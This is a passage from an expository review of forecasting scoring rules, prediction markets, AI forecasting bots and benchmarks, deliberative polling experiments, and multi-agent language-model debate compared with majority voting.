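where $p$ is the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% scores 0 and certainty in the right answer would score 100. A forecast of 80% earns 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it doesn't. Someone who believes 80% therefore expects 28 points from saying so. Saying 90% would lower that to 21, and saying 99% would lower it to −34.

The peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question. It is 100 times the average difference between the forecaster's log score and each other person's. If three people say 80%, 60% and 50% and the event happens, their peer scores are about +38, −5 and −33. Peer scores on a question add up to zero, so nobody can rise in the rankings just by choosing easy questions that everyone gets right.

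### Rewards for forecasting early

Metaculus averages each score over the whole time a question is open. A forecast stands until its author changes it. The time before a person's first forecast scores zero and reduces their coverage.

Suppose two people both forecast 80%. One enters it when the question opens and the other halfway through, and neither changes it.

| | Entered at the start | Entered halfway |
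|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 50% |
| Baseline score if the event happens | +68 | +34 |
| Baseline score if it doesn't | −132 | −66 |
| Average score expected by someone who believes 80% | +28 | +14 |

The early forecaster gains twice as many points for the same correct forecast, but also risks losing twice as many. Entering early therefore helps only people who expect to score above zero. On the baseline score, that includes anyone who can predict better than a coin toss and has a realistic idea of how much they know. On the peer score, it includes only people who expect to beat the other forecasters.

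Time-averaging also rewards prompt updates, especially when news shows that a forecast was wrong. Suppose someone forecasts 80% on a 100-day question, and news on day 50 nearly settles it. Waiting 20 days to update lowers their score by about 6 points if the news makes the event almost certain and they move to 99%, but by about 46 points if it makes the event almost impossible and they move to 1%.

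Some questions can resolve early, such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. Metaculus still divides the total score by the question's full planned length and counts the remaining days as zero. If it divided only by the days the question was open, people could game the score by starting close to 100% and lowering their forecasts later. On a ten-day question, a first-day forecast would make up the whole score if the event happened that day, but only a tenth of the score if it never happened. Because Metaculus uses the full length, someone who correctly predicts an early event can get a disappointingly small score.

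Tournaments rank people by the sum of their peer scores, so starting late counts against a forecaster. Metaculus also gives medals for "peer accuracy", which it calculates by dividing the sum of a person's peer scores by the sum of their coverage, according to its *Medals FAQ*. A forecaster who beats the others by 20 points for half of a question's duration gets a peer score of 10, and dividing that by their coverage of 0.5 gives 20. Metaculus treats any total coverage below 30 questions as 30, so nobody can win a medal with a few lucky forecasts.

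A tournament's prizes can undo the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule creates. If only first place pays and most people honestly say 80%, someone who says 99% will beat them all whenever the event happens. Sempere and Lawsen argued in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that Metaculus tournaments gave people reasons to distort their probabilities like this and to keep useful information from their rivals. Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided prizes in proportion to the square of each person's total score. This spreads the money more widely, but a total of 200 still earns four times as much as a total of 100, so gambling on extreme forecasts can be profitable when there are few questions. Metaculus describes the system as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions.

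### Scoring one moment

A spot score counts only the forecast standing at one set moment, usually when the site reveals the crowd's forecast. In the earlier example, if that moment comes a tenth of the way through the question, the first forecaster gets 68 points and the second gets nothing. People still have to forecast by a deadline, but they can then ignore the question without losing points. A spot score therefore rewards judgement without requiring constant monitoring, but it gives nobody a reason to correct a forecast if the news changes after the deadline.

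Sylvain (2023) explains in *Scores and medals* why Metaculus chose time-averaging. Metaculus wants to give the public accurate forecasts at all times, so it wants people to keep updating. It thinks one-off scoring suits contests where everyone forecasts at the same time. It also admits that time-averaging can give someone with excellent judgement a poor score because they were too busy to update. As possible remedies, it suggested ranking people by their forecasts at the end of the hidden period or a tenth of the way through each question.

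A proper scoring rule does not discourage copying. Forecasters who trust the crowd's median more than their own guess are being honest when they enter the median. They also score well, because the median is more accurate than most of the individual forecasts it is drawn from. When Metaculus announced its new scores in 2023, a reader asked whether people could collect endless baseline points by copying. The company agreed that constant copying would earn a high baseline ranking. It said that hiding the crowd's forecast for a period helped, that it was watching for the problem, and that it might exclude forecasts close to the crowd's from some accuracy measures.

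That last idea would also penalise people who reach the crowd's answer independently. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes an alternative, the contribution score, which measures how much a person's forecast improves the group's combined forecast. Someone who enters exactly the median earns nothing because the median doesn't change.

### What small, frequent updates reveal

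*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studies whether good forecasters simply update more when a score rewards updating. It uses data from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The data contain more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions about world affairs. The main analysis follows 515 people who forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's predictions.

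The average person made an initial forecast and one update per question, and that update moved the probability by 20 percentage points. The researchers repeatedly split the questions at random into two halves, then used people's updating habits in one half to predict their accuracy in the other. The table gives average Brier scores for four groups of forecasters. This version of the score runs from 0 to 2, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.5.

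| | Infrequent updates | Frequent updates |
|---|---|---|
| Large updates | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Small updates | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Making small updates and updating often seem to reflect different strengths. People who made small updates were already more accurate in their first forecasts and did better on reasoning tests, but they didn't click on more news links. Frequent updaters started out no more accurate than anyone else, but they logged in more often, read more news, and made much better final forecasts. A time-averaged score therefore rewards both good initial judgement and diligence, while an early spot score mostly leaves out diligence.

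Forecasters who often returned to a question and re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate than others, despite the extra effort.

The link between small updates and accuracy is a correlation, and telling people to make smaller updates would probably make their forecasts worse. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each update had been smaller or larger. Shrinking the updates made the forecasts up to 4% less accurate, while enlarging the updates by 20% to 30% made the forecasts 0.3% more accurate. Good forecasters made small changes because their earlier forecasts needed little correction.

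The project had also randomly assigned about half of its forecasters to an hour of training. The training advised them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several sources. It improved accuracy by 8% to 10%. Trained forecasters also made 12% smaller updates, although nobody had told them to make small updates.

Beyond some point, updating more often may also stop helping. Superforecasters, the top 2% in each season, averaged 5.1 forecasts per question once they worked in teams, and within that group update frequency no longer clearly predicted accuracy. Small updates may be a poorer sign of skill in fields where large shifts are common, such as drug trials or football matches, because one result can justify a very large change in a forecast.

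### Markets and scored polls

A prediction market rewards early information through its price. Traders buy and sell a share that pays $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. Suppose a share costs 40 cents when news raises the true probability to 90%. The first trader to act expects to make 50 cents per share. Someone who reasons just as well an hour later may have to pay 89 cents, and would then expect to make only 1 cent.

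Traders don't have to keep updating a forecast, but they can profit by finding prices that don't yet reflect the news. A trader who independently reaches the same estimate as an earlier trader earns almost nothing, even though a crowd's accuracy depends partly on many independent estimates.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) directly compares markets with polls in the same tournament. The researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in markets or to state probabilities in polls that ranked them by Brier score. The participants forecast 261 events over two seasons, and market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts in both seasons.

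The result reversed when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and adjusted the combined probabilities to correct for over- or underconfidence. Team polls then beat the markets, with the biggest advantage at the start of long questions. Teams had up to 15 members (Penn Almanac, *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*). The comparison excluded superforecasters (Penn Today, *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*), so a few exceptional people don't explain the result.

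Random assignment makes this experiment good evidence about whole systems, but the winning polls differed from the markets in several ways. Poll members worked together, and the researchers processed their forecasts statistically but didn't do the same to the market prices. The experiment therefore doesn't show that stating a probability is better than trading on it. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, found that combining market prices with people's stated probabilities was more accurate than prices alone, so the prices didn't reflect everything people knew.

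Real money creates another problem for questions about the distant future, because traders could invest it elsewhere. *Mantic Monday* considers a market that keeps traders' stakes in an index fund growing 5% a year. After a century, each dollar staked would be worth $131, or $138 for a trader who also corrected a 5% error in the market's price. A trader who instead spent that effort finding shares that grow 6% a year would have $339. A scored poll ties up no money, but its forecasters may die before distant questions are scored.

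### AI forecasters

Metaculus ranks AI bots by the sum of their spot peer scores. In spring 2026 it used this ranking for a tournament with a $50,000 prize pool. Spot scores are a sensible choice because a bot can check the news every hour, so a time-averaged score would partly measure how often its owner paid to run it.

The bots have improved quickly. Before the near-tie of summer 2026, a team of the ten best trailed the professional forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Between two forecasters on a yes-or-no question, a 20-point gap is like giving the actual outcome 49% instead of 60%, and a 1.25-point gap is like giving it 59.3% instead of 60%. Wilson reports that nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in spring, but only four did in the summer.

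Past scores also help in choosing which bots' forecasts to use. In the summer tournament, a combined forecast from all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. Including hundreds of weaker bots made the group perform much worse than its ten best members, which were selected by their forecast scores.

Bots also compete directly with the public. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot called laertes led the Summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August 2026 with 661 points, ahead of a person with 621. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

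Copying is harder to rule out on ForecastBench, another test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, built by Cassi AI, ranks slightly above them on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites. The superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute has to compare results from different questions and dates.

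On those market questions, forecasters can see the crowd's probability from ten days before their answers are due. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the superforecasters saw the prices too.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what a forecaster would score on ForecastBench by submitting the market price as the forecast. Copying the price scores 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where always saying 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's own baseline models averaged 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by submitting the price unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

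Without that correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the price. Dominus thinks the uncorrected results are fair for these two, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. But Cassi's system had attracted attention by ranking highly on the same test, so its selection wasn't independent of its results.

Some AI companies trade on prediction markets instead of competing on leaderboards. Alexander met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on one such market in seven months. That is one person's account, and successful founders are the most likely to tell such stories. Traders can also profit by reading the news faster than everyone else, so profits alone don't show good judgement.

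### Proper scores for training and judging

Tournament prizes go to the people who build bots, but a developer can also use a proper score directly as the reward when training a model. If training rewards only right answers, a model that is 60% sure gets the same reward whether it reports 60% or 99%. If the reward is the log score of its stated probability, it averages −0.67 by reporting 60% and −1.85 by reporting 99%.

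An organiser could pay the judge of a debate in the same way. A judge paid only for choosing the correct side would earn as much for a guess as for a firm conclusion. Under the baseline formula, a judge who gives the correct side 51% earns about 3 points, and one who gives it 99% earns about 99. But a judge misled by a clever debater will honestly report the wrong probability. A judge who is 90% sure of the false answer loses 232 points, and losing them doesn't correct the answer. A judge can learn from repeated scores to be less sure, or an organiser can use them to choose better judges, but the scores don't supply the missing evidence.

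Forecasts can only be scored on questions whose answers become known. Writing such questions takes care, and even professionals often have to cancel one or settle a dispute about its wording. Many debates, such as whether a country should lower its voting age, have no outcome to wait for. An organiser could instead ask whether turnout at the next election would exceed 65% if the country made the change, but that question never resolves if the voting age stays the same.

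Atanasov and Himmelstein review ways to score forecasters without using outcomes. One of them, proxy scoring, measures the squared distance between a person's forecast, $p$, and the crowd's combined forecast, $c$. A person minimises the expected value of $(p-c)^2$ by reporting the $c$ they expect, so reporting their true belief is best only if they expect the crowd to agree with them on average. Someone with good evidence for 80% who expects the crowd to say 30% does best by reporting 30%.

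Another method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. If people expect 20% to choose an answer and 40% do, those who chose it gain. This gives people with unpopular views a reason to state them, but it can also reward a mistake that is more common than people expected.

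Organisers can also use questions that resolve to identify skilled forecasters, then give their views more weight on questions that don't. Past accuracy is the best guide to skill, and how people update their forecasts can help before they have a track record. But being good at predicting elections doesn't necessarily make someone better at deciding who should be allowed to vote.

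## Moderated discussion in small groups

A deliberative poll is meant to show what a cross-section of the public would think about a question after reading about it and discussing it. The question can be one that no scoring rule can settle, such as whether a country should lower its voting age. Participants are surveyed before and after, but they can change their minds at any point in between, including while they read the briefing at home. Two experiments test which part of the process changes opinions.

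### The steps of a deliberative poll

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer a survey, read a briefing, discuss the issue in moderated groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. Many drop out after the first survey. Before a poll around New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002, interviewers questioned 1,032 people, of whom 133 attended the weekend event and were paid $200 each. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues report in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010) that those who attended were similar in age, income and sex to those who didn't, but 33% had been to graduate school, compared with 22% of the others.

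In larger polls, an advisory committee whose members hold opposing views checks the briefing for balance. The organisers randomly assign people to groups, usually of about 13 to 15. Moderators keep the conversation civil and on topic without giving an opinion. Everyone fills in the final questionnaire in private.

The groups don't vote on the issue or try to agree on it. Citizens' juries, by contrast, usually aim for a joint recommendation, which gives people a reason to go along with the majority.

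### Two topics in opposite orders

The New Haven poll covered two local issues: how much passenger service the regional airport should have, and whether towns should share the property tax they collect from new businesses. Everyone received a briefing on both. On Saturday morning, eight randomly chosen groups discussed the airport and questioned experts about it, while the other eight did the same with tax sharing. All the groups then filled in the questionnaire and swapped topics. On Sunday, everyone returned to both issues.

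By the middle survey, both halves had received the same invitation and briefing, and the same chance to talk to their families about the issues. They differed only in what they had discussed that morning. The table shows average support for voluntary or state-encouraged tax sharing minus support for leaving each town in control of its own revenue, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| | Before the event | After the first session | End of the weekend |
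|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed tax sharing first (68 people) | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Discussed the airport first (64 people) | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |

Each half changed its views mainly after its own session on tax sharing, and the two halves ended up with nearly the same views. Knowledge followed the same pattern. The share of correct answers to two factual questions about tax sharing rose from 24% to 64% in the half that had just discussed it, and from 27% to 34% in the other half.

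The airport results were different. By the middle survey, the half that had discussed the airport had moved 0.17 points towards ending the service, and the other half had moved 0.09, a difference that could easily be chance. The other half also didn't move further when it later discussed the airport. Farrar and colleagues think most of the small change happened before the weekend, as people read the briefing and talked at home. They suspect that opinions on the airport were already settled, because the main local newspaper had run 74 articles about it in the previous year and mentioned tax sharing only seven times. That is plausible, but with only two issues, any other difference between them would explain the results equally well.

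Discussing tax sharing also brought people's preferences closer to being single-peaked, which means that the options can be placed along a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it. Without single-peaked preferences, majority voting can go in circles. Suppose three voters rank options X, Y and Z. The first prefers X to Y to Z, the second Y to Z to X, and the third Z to X to Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so whichever option wins, a majority would rather have another. This can't happen if the preferences are single-peaked. If the third voter instead prefers Z to Y to X, all three rankings fit the line X, Y, Z, and Y beats both of the others.

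Farrar and colleagues measured how close the participants came to this with

$$S = \frac{m}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of people and $m$ is the largest number whose rankings fit a single line. By the middle survey, $S$ for tax sharing had risen from 0.47 to 0.78 in the half that had discussed it, and from 0.56 to 0.63 in the other half. A higher $S$ makes it more likely that a majority vote has a clear winner. It doesn't make the winner a better policy, because people can agree on how the options line up and still choose a bad one.

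### A video with and without a meeting

Everyone in the New Haven experiment received a briefing, so it can't show what a briefing achieves by itself. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) tested a briefing on its own in Tanzania, which had discovered natural gas worth about 15 times its annual economic output. Interviewers asked 2,001 adults across the country what the government should do with the gas. A randomly chosen 702 of them then watched a half-hour video on the arguments for and against various policies. The researchers invited 401 of those viewers, also chosen at random, to a two-day deliberative poll in Dar es Salaam, and 370 came. Some weeks later, interviewers phoned everyone in the sample and reached 93%.

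The table shows the effect of each treatment compared with people who received neither, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Video only | Video and invitation to the event |
|---|---|---|
| Support for exporting gas | −0.02 | 0.27 |
| Support for saving the revenue | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Support for cash payments to households | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Support for social spending over infrastructure | 0.03 | 0.13 |
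| Support for transparency | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Score on a quiz about the gas | 0.13 | 0.33 |

The video taught people some facts but had no detectable effect on any of the five policy views. The invitation to the event clearly changed three of them, and the change in support for transparency was borderline statistically significant. Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation changed opinions and information alone did not.

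The evidence so far supports the event as a whole over a briefing, but it doesn't show that people learn more from each other than from the experts, because the event also provided more information. Participants spent two days there and heard experts answer their questions, while the comparison group watched a half-hour video. The New Haven sessions also combined group discussion with expert panels, and Farrar and colleagues leave open which of the two mattered more. Organisers could test this by having some participants spend the same two days listening to the experts without any small-group discussion.

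Sandefur and colleagues also considered whether opinions had moved towards a set of "right" answers. Economists they consulted thought Tanzania would gain from exporting its gas, and the event increased support for exports. But participants still wanted to spend the money quickly, against the traditional advice of the International Monetary Fund, which some of the Fund's own analysts had softened. In a separate survey, 124 people from Tanzanian government, universities, charities and development banks were less keen on exporting gas than the public was. On exports, the event therefore moved people towards the economists and away from their own country's elite, and neither group's opinion can be used as the standard for a right answer.

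### America in One Room

In September 2019, America in One Room brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, and rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions at about the same times, with no briefing or organised discussion. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. For each one, at least 15% of Republicans started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Democrats at the other, and most others in each party who took a side leaned towards their own party's end.

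*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two parties' average positions moved closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals. Some changes reached 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the toughest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The control group hardly changed. The parties didn't always meet in the middle, because both could move in the same direction and still end up closer.

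The researchers surveyed everyone again ten months later, in July 2020. The table shows the participants' average position on the polarised proposals in each area, from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
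| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

The three largest shifts had mostly disappeared. On immigration, people had gone about 70% of the way back to where they started. Across all five areas, the remaining effect on policy views appears to vanish once the researchers account for changes in the control group. The event may have had a more lasting effect on behaviour. Participants still differed significantly from the control group a year later in how they intended to vote and how they voted. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement.

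They argue that people's return to their earlier views doesn't matter for public consultation, since its purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable if the weekend improved people's judgement and they later forgot, during a bitter election campaign, what they had learned. But perhaps the weekend only swayed them temporarily, and their earlier views were better founded. A survey of opinions can't distinguish between these explanations.

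The control group makes it unlikely that news or repeated questioning caused the shifts. But the comparison is between a whole weekend and nothing, so it can't show which part of the weekend mattered. The 2021 paper justifies bringing people together by citing the New Haven and Tanzanian experiments as evidence that information alone changes few opinions. The Tanzanian experiment supports that claim better than the New Haven one, where most of the small change in opinion about the airport seems to have come before anyone met.

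### What people say in the groups

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts from a 2021 online deliberative poll in which 617 people connected with 38 American colleges discussed eight proposals, such as electing the president by national popular vote and giving every adult $1,000 a month. A software moderator limited each speaker to 45 seconds at a time (a later section covers AI moderators).

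GPT-4 rated 6,232 statements from 1 to 5 on justification, meaning whether they included examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point, and on novelty, meaning whether they introduced new ideas. A newer model, GPT-4o, marked each statement as opposing the proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). Goyal and colleagues then averaged these scores for each group's discussion of each proposal and related them to the change in the group's average opinion, on a scale from 0 to 10. The main part of their result is

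$$\text{change} = 1.60\,S + 0.47\,(S \times J) - 0.12\,(S \times N) + \dots$$

where $S$, $J$ and $N$ are the support, justification and novelty expressed in the discussion, each measured from its average. The dots stand for justification and novelty on their own, the group's initial opinion, the length of the discussion and the proposal.

If one discussion is half a point more supportive than another and both have average justification and novelty, the formula predicts a shift 0.8 points larger. If both discussions instead score one point above average on justification, the predicted difference is about 1.0. Novelty had no significant effect on this relationship. The pattern was similar among people who said nothing about a proposal, so it doesn't only reflect speakers announcing opinions they had already changed.

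Even so, this is a correlation, and this poll had no control group. A good briefing could have changed both what some people said and what the silent members thought.

The contrast between justification and novelty is also weaker than it looks. The estimate for novelty is imprecise, with a 95% range from about −0.69 to 0.45, so novelty could matter almost as much as justification. If the two estimates are roughly independent, their difference isn't statistically significant either. Goyal and colleagues rightly suggest that their measure of novelty may need another look, but the data are too weak to support their recommendation that moderators emphasize giving reasons more than introducing new information.

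A speaker's score for justification also has little to do with whether the claim is true. A speaker can score highly with a vivid story about one neighbour who misused a benefit, even if the case isn't typical. If such stories persuade people, a group may move far in the wrong direction.

### The objection that groups distort opinions

Critics distrust opinions formed in groups for several reasons. Members may converge because they want approval. Cass Sunstein predicted in 2002 that discussion would push a group further in the direction it already leaned. Lynn Sanders warned in 1997 that men, richer people and the better educated would impose their views.

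Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, tested all three predictions on 21 deliberative polls with 372 small groups, which gave them 2,601 cases of one group discussing one issue. They put opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. If $s$ is the spread of opinion in a group (its standard deviation) and $\bar a$ its average opinion, with 1 and 2 for before and after, the three distortions are

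$$H = s_1 - s_2, \qquad P = (\bar a_2 - \bar a_1)\,g, \qquad D = (\bar a_2 - \bar a_1)\,r$$

Homogenisation, $H$, is positive if opinions draw closer together. Polarisation, $P$, is positive if the group moves towards the nearer extreme, because the factor $g$ is 1 if the group starts above the midpoint of 0.5 and −1 if it starts below. Domination, $D$, is positive if the group moves in the direction of its advantaged members, because the factor $r$ is 1 if those members start above the group's average and −1 if they start below. If a group's average rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and its men, the advantaged members, started at 0.5, the group has polarised ($P = 0.1$) but moved away from its men ($D = -0.1$).

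| Distortion | Share of cases where it occurred | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarisation | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination by sex, education, income or all three | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

If discussion had no systematic effect, each distortion would occur in about half of the cases. Only homogenisation was more common than that, and it was weak. Just two people in a group of 20 moving 0.1 towards the average would produce about as much. The average participant's answer moved by 0.2, so the small numbers don't mean that people kept their original answers.

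This is good evidence against a general tendency for these groups to polarise or to follow their better-off members. It is weaker evidence against domination by a few talkative people, because Luskin and colleagues measured only whether groups moved towards their advantaged members. If an eloquent shop assistant persuades a group of lawyers, that counts as the opposite of domination on their measure, even though one person has swayed everyone.

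The results also apply only to discussions run in this way. Luskin and colleagues think deliberative polls avoid distortion because they mix people at random, discourage shows of hands and don't ask for a joint decision. They had no comparison group that discussed the same issues without those rules, so they haven't tested this explanation. *Beyond Polarization* cites a review of 80 papers on deliberation more generally, which found that polarisation increased about as often as it decreased.

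Sandefur and colleagues tested for influence within groups more directly. They randomly assigned participants and facilitators to 25 groups, so they could check whether people ended up closer to the initial views of others in their group. Facilitators' opinions had almost no effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a large one. In earlier discussions about oil money in São Tomé and Príncipe, by contrast, the discussion leaders had driven the results. The Tanzanian facilitators had instructions to encourage participants to speak and not to share their own opinions. Sandefur and colleagues also found no sign that other members' initial views mattered, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate influence.

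Studies without a control group can exaggerate how much discussion brings people's opinions closer together. In 2022 and 2023, Stanford's online platform hosted two large deliberative polls with Meta, the first with 6,342 participants in 32 countries. Goyal and colleagues compared the participants with randomly assigned control groups, who filled in the two surveys but did not deliberate. Answering twice was enough to make the control groups' opinions less spread out on almost every question. Among the people who deliberated, opinions became more spread out on 39% of questions in 2022 and 9% in 2023.

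Deliberation also changed who held the higher and lower opinions. Agreement between people's order before and after (Kendall's tau) was typically 0.25 among deliberators in 2022 and 0.30 among controls. Goyal and colleagues take this reshuffling as a sign that people reconsidered their views, since a group that simply drifted in one direction would keep its order. But tired participants who answered the second survey carelessly would also change the order.

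Fishkin holds the trademark on Deliberative Polling, which he uses to support research at his Stanford centre. He also co-wrote the New Haven, Tanzanian and America in One Room studies and *Deliberative Distortions?*. The two randomised experiments still have strong designs, but the method needs more tests by people with no stake in it.

### Questions with known answers

Deliberative polls show that people change their opinions and become better informed, though not that their new opinions are more accurate. In New Haven, the share of correct answers to eight factual questions rose from 37% to 59%, but nobody could mark the participants' views on tax sharing right or wrong.

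Knowledge can also spread to people who did not take part in the discussion. In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of 20 to 24 voters spends four or five days on a ballot proposal. They question supporters, opponents and neutral experts, then write a one-page guide for other voters. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) pooled experiments on 13 such panels in five states, with 10,872 people. The researchers randomly chose who read the panel's page, and the rest read the official voter guide or nothing. Everyone then judged whether factual claims about the proposal were true.

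Reading the panel's page made voters' factual beliefs more accurate. Among white voters, the share who were confident and correct was about ten percentage points higher for readers than for non-readers, and among Hispanic voters it was about seven points higher. However, the page contained the claims voters were tested on, so readers had an advantage over people who had read nothing. The experiments show that a panel can produce a page that informs other voters, but they don't establish whether the panel's discussions made the page better than one a good journalist would have written.

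Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tested discussion more directly, with an audience of 5,180 at a public event in Buenos Aires in 2015. From the stage, one of the researchers asked eight questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave people 20 seconds to write down each estimate privately. Neighbours then formed groups of five, with a sixth person to record their answers, and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

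Many groups returned incomplete answer sheets, so the main results come from 280 groups, or 1,400 people. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first estimates. People's individual estimates also had 31% less error after the discussion.

Four groups can beat the average of 1,400 people because averaging doesn't remove a bias that most people share. The groups' answers were less biased than the plain average of their members' first estimates. This advantage appeared only when the researchers combined several groups' answers, since the answers of one or two groups weren't reliably better than the first estimates of the same five or ten people.

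Discussion also did well for the time it took. Twenty people who each spend 20 seconds alone and a minute in discussion use about 27 minutes in total per question, while the 1,400 first estimates took about 467 minutes. A fairer comparison is with people who spend the extra minute thinking alone. Navajas and colleagues partly address this with the four questions that nobody discussed. Averaging people's second answers to those questions instead of their first reduced the error by less than 3%, so a second attempt wasn't enough by itself. But people had only 20 more seconds for these questions, compared with 80 for the ones they discussed. Every group also discussed the same four questions, which may have been easier to improve on.

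A few wild guesses can spoil a plain average, so Navajas and colleagues removed extreme outliers and also tried seven formulas for combining each group's first estimates, including the median and an average weighted by confidence. The answers that groups reached by talking were more accurate than those from any of the formulas. This result is stronger than the comparison with the whole crowd's average, because the formulas used estimates from the same five people who talked.

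The researchers repeated the experiment with 100 students and asked them afterwards what their groups had done in that minute. "We shared arguments and reasoned together" scored between 7.4 and 8.0 out of 10, depending on the question, while "We averaged our estimates" scored between 3.5 and 5.0. People may misremember how they reached agreement, and saying they reasoned together is more flattering than saying they followed the loudest person.

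A group that shares its reasoning could beat any average of its members' guesses by splitting the problem into parts. Suppose a football tournament has 64 matches with an average of 2.5 goals each, for a total of 160. Ana knows the number of matches but thinks there are 1.5 goals per match, so she guesses 96. Luis knows the average number of goals but thinks there are only 40 matches, so he guesses 100. Any weighted average of their guesses falls between 96 and 100. If they compare their reasoning instead, Ana can supply the 64 and Luis the 2.5, and they get 160. This works only if they can tell which of them is right about each part. If they trust the wrong person both times, they get 60, which is worse than either guess.

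Keeping the groups separate also helped. Discussion made answers more similar within each group but increased the differences between groups. Combining answers from different groups therefore gave 26% less error on average than combining the same number of answers from complete groups. Five revised answers, each from a different group, were more accurate than the average of every first estimate in the auditorium, though they drew on the knowledge of 25 people because each group had five members.

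## Discussion among language models compared with a simple vote

The small groups in Buenos Aires beat every average of their own members' guesses, apparently because people shared their reasoning as well as their numbers. Language models can read each other's reasoning too. But a developer who wants better answers can more simply ask a model several times and take the most common answer.

### How the agents debate

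Du and colleagues introduced multi-agent debate in 2023, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, and many later studies follow their procedure closely. An ordinary program runs it:

1. The program sends the question to each agent separately. Each agent writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. The program builds a new prompt for each agent, containing the other agents' responses, the agent's own last response and the question. The prompt tells the agent to use the other responses as advice and give an updated answer.
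3. All the agents answer at once, so each sees only responses from the round before.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. It finds the final answer in each agent's last response and takes the most common one.

The agents never question each other directly. They only read and rewrite.

Step 5 may explain part of debate's early success. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested two ways of finding the final answer when five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved school maths problems. With the method from the 2023 work, debate scored 75% and a vote on the agents' first answers scored 67%. When the researchers told agents to write the final answer in a set format, debate scored 89% and the vote scored 94%. The older method had missed some correct answers because of how the agents wrote them.

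### Why an exchange may add nothing

Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect little from discussion. In their model, an agent's belief is a list of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer 60% of the time. After each round, the agent reads everyone's answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the matching count for each answer it reads.

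Suppose three identical agents start with counts of 3 and 2. Each then adds three answers to its counts, for a total of 8.

| Right answers among the three | Probability | Belief in the right answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |

Weighted by probability, the last column averages 60%, exactly where the agents started. The same thing happens with any starting counts. If an agent's counts add up to $S$, a share $p$ of them belongs to the right answer, and the agent reads $n$ answers that are each right with probability $p$, its expected new share is

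$$\frac{pS + np}{S + n} = p$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. Likewise, some debates move towards the truth and others move away from it, but on average the agents get no closer.

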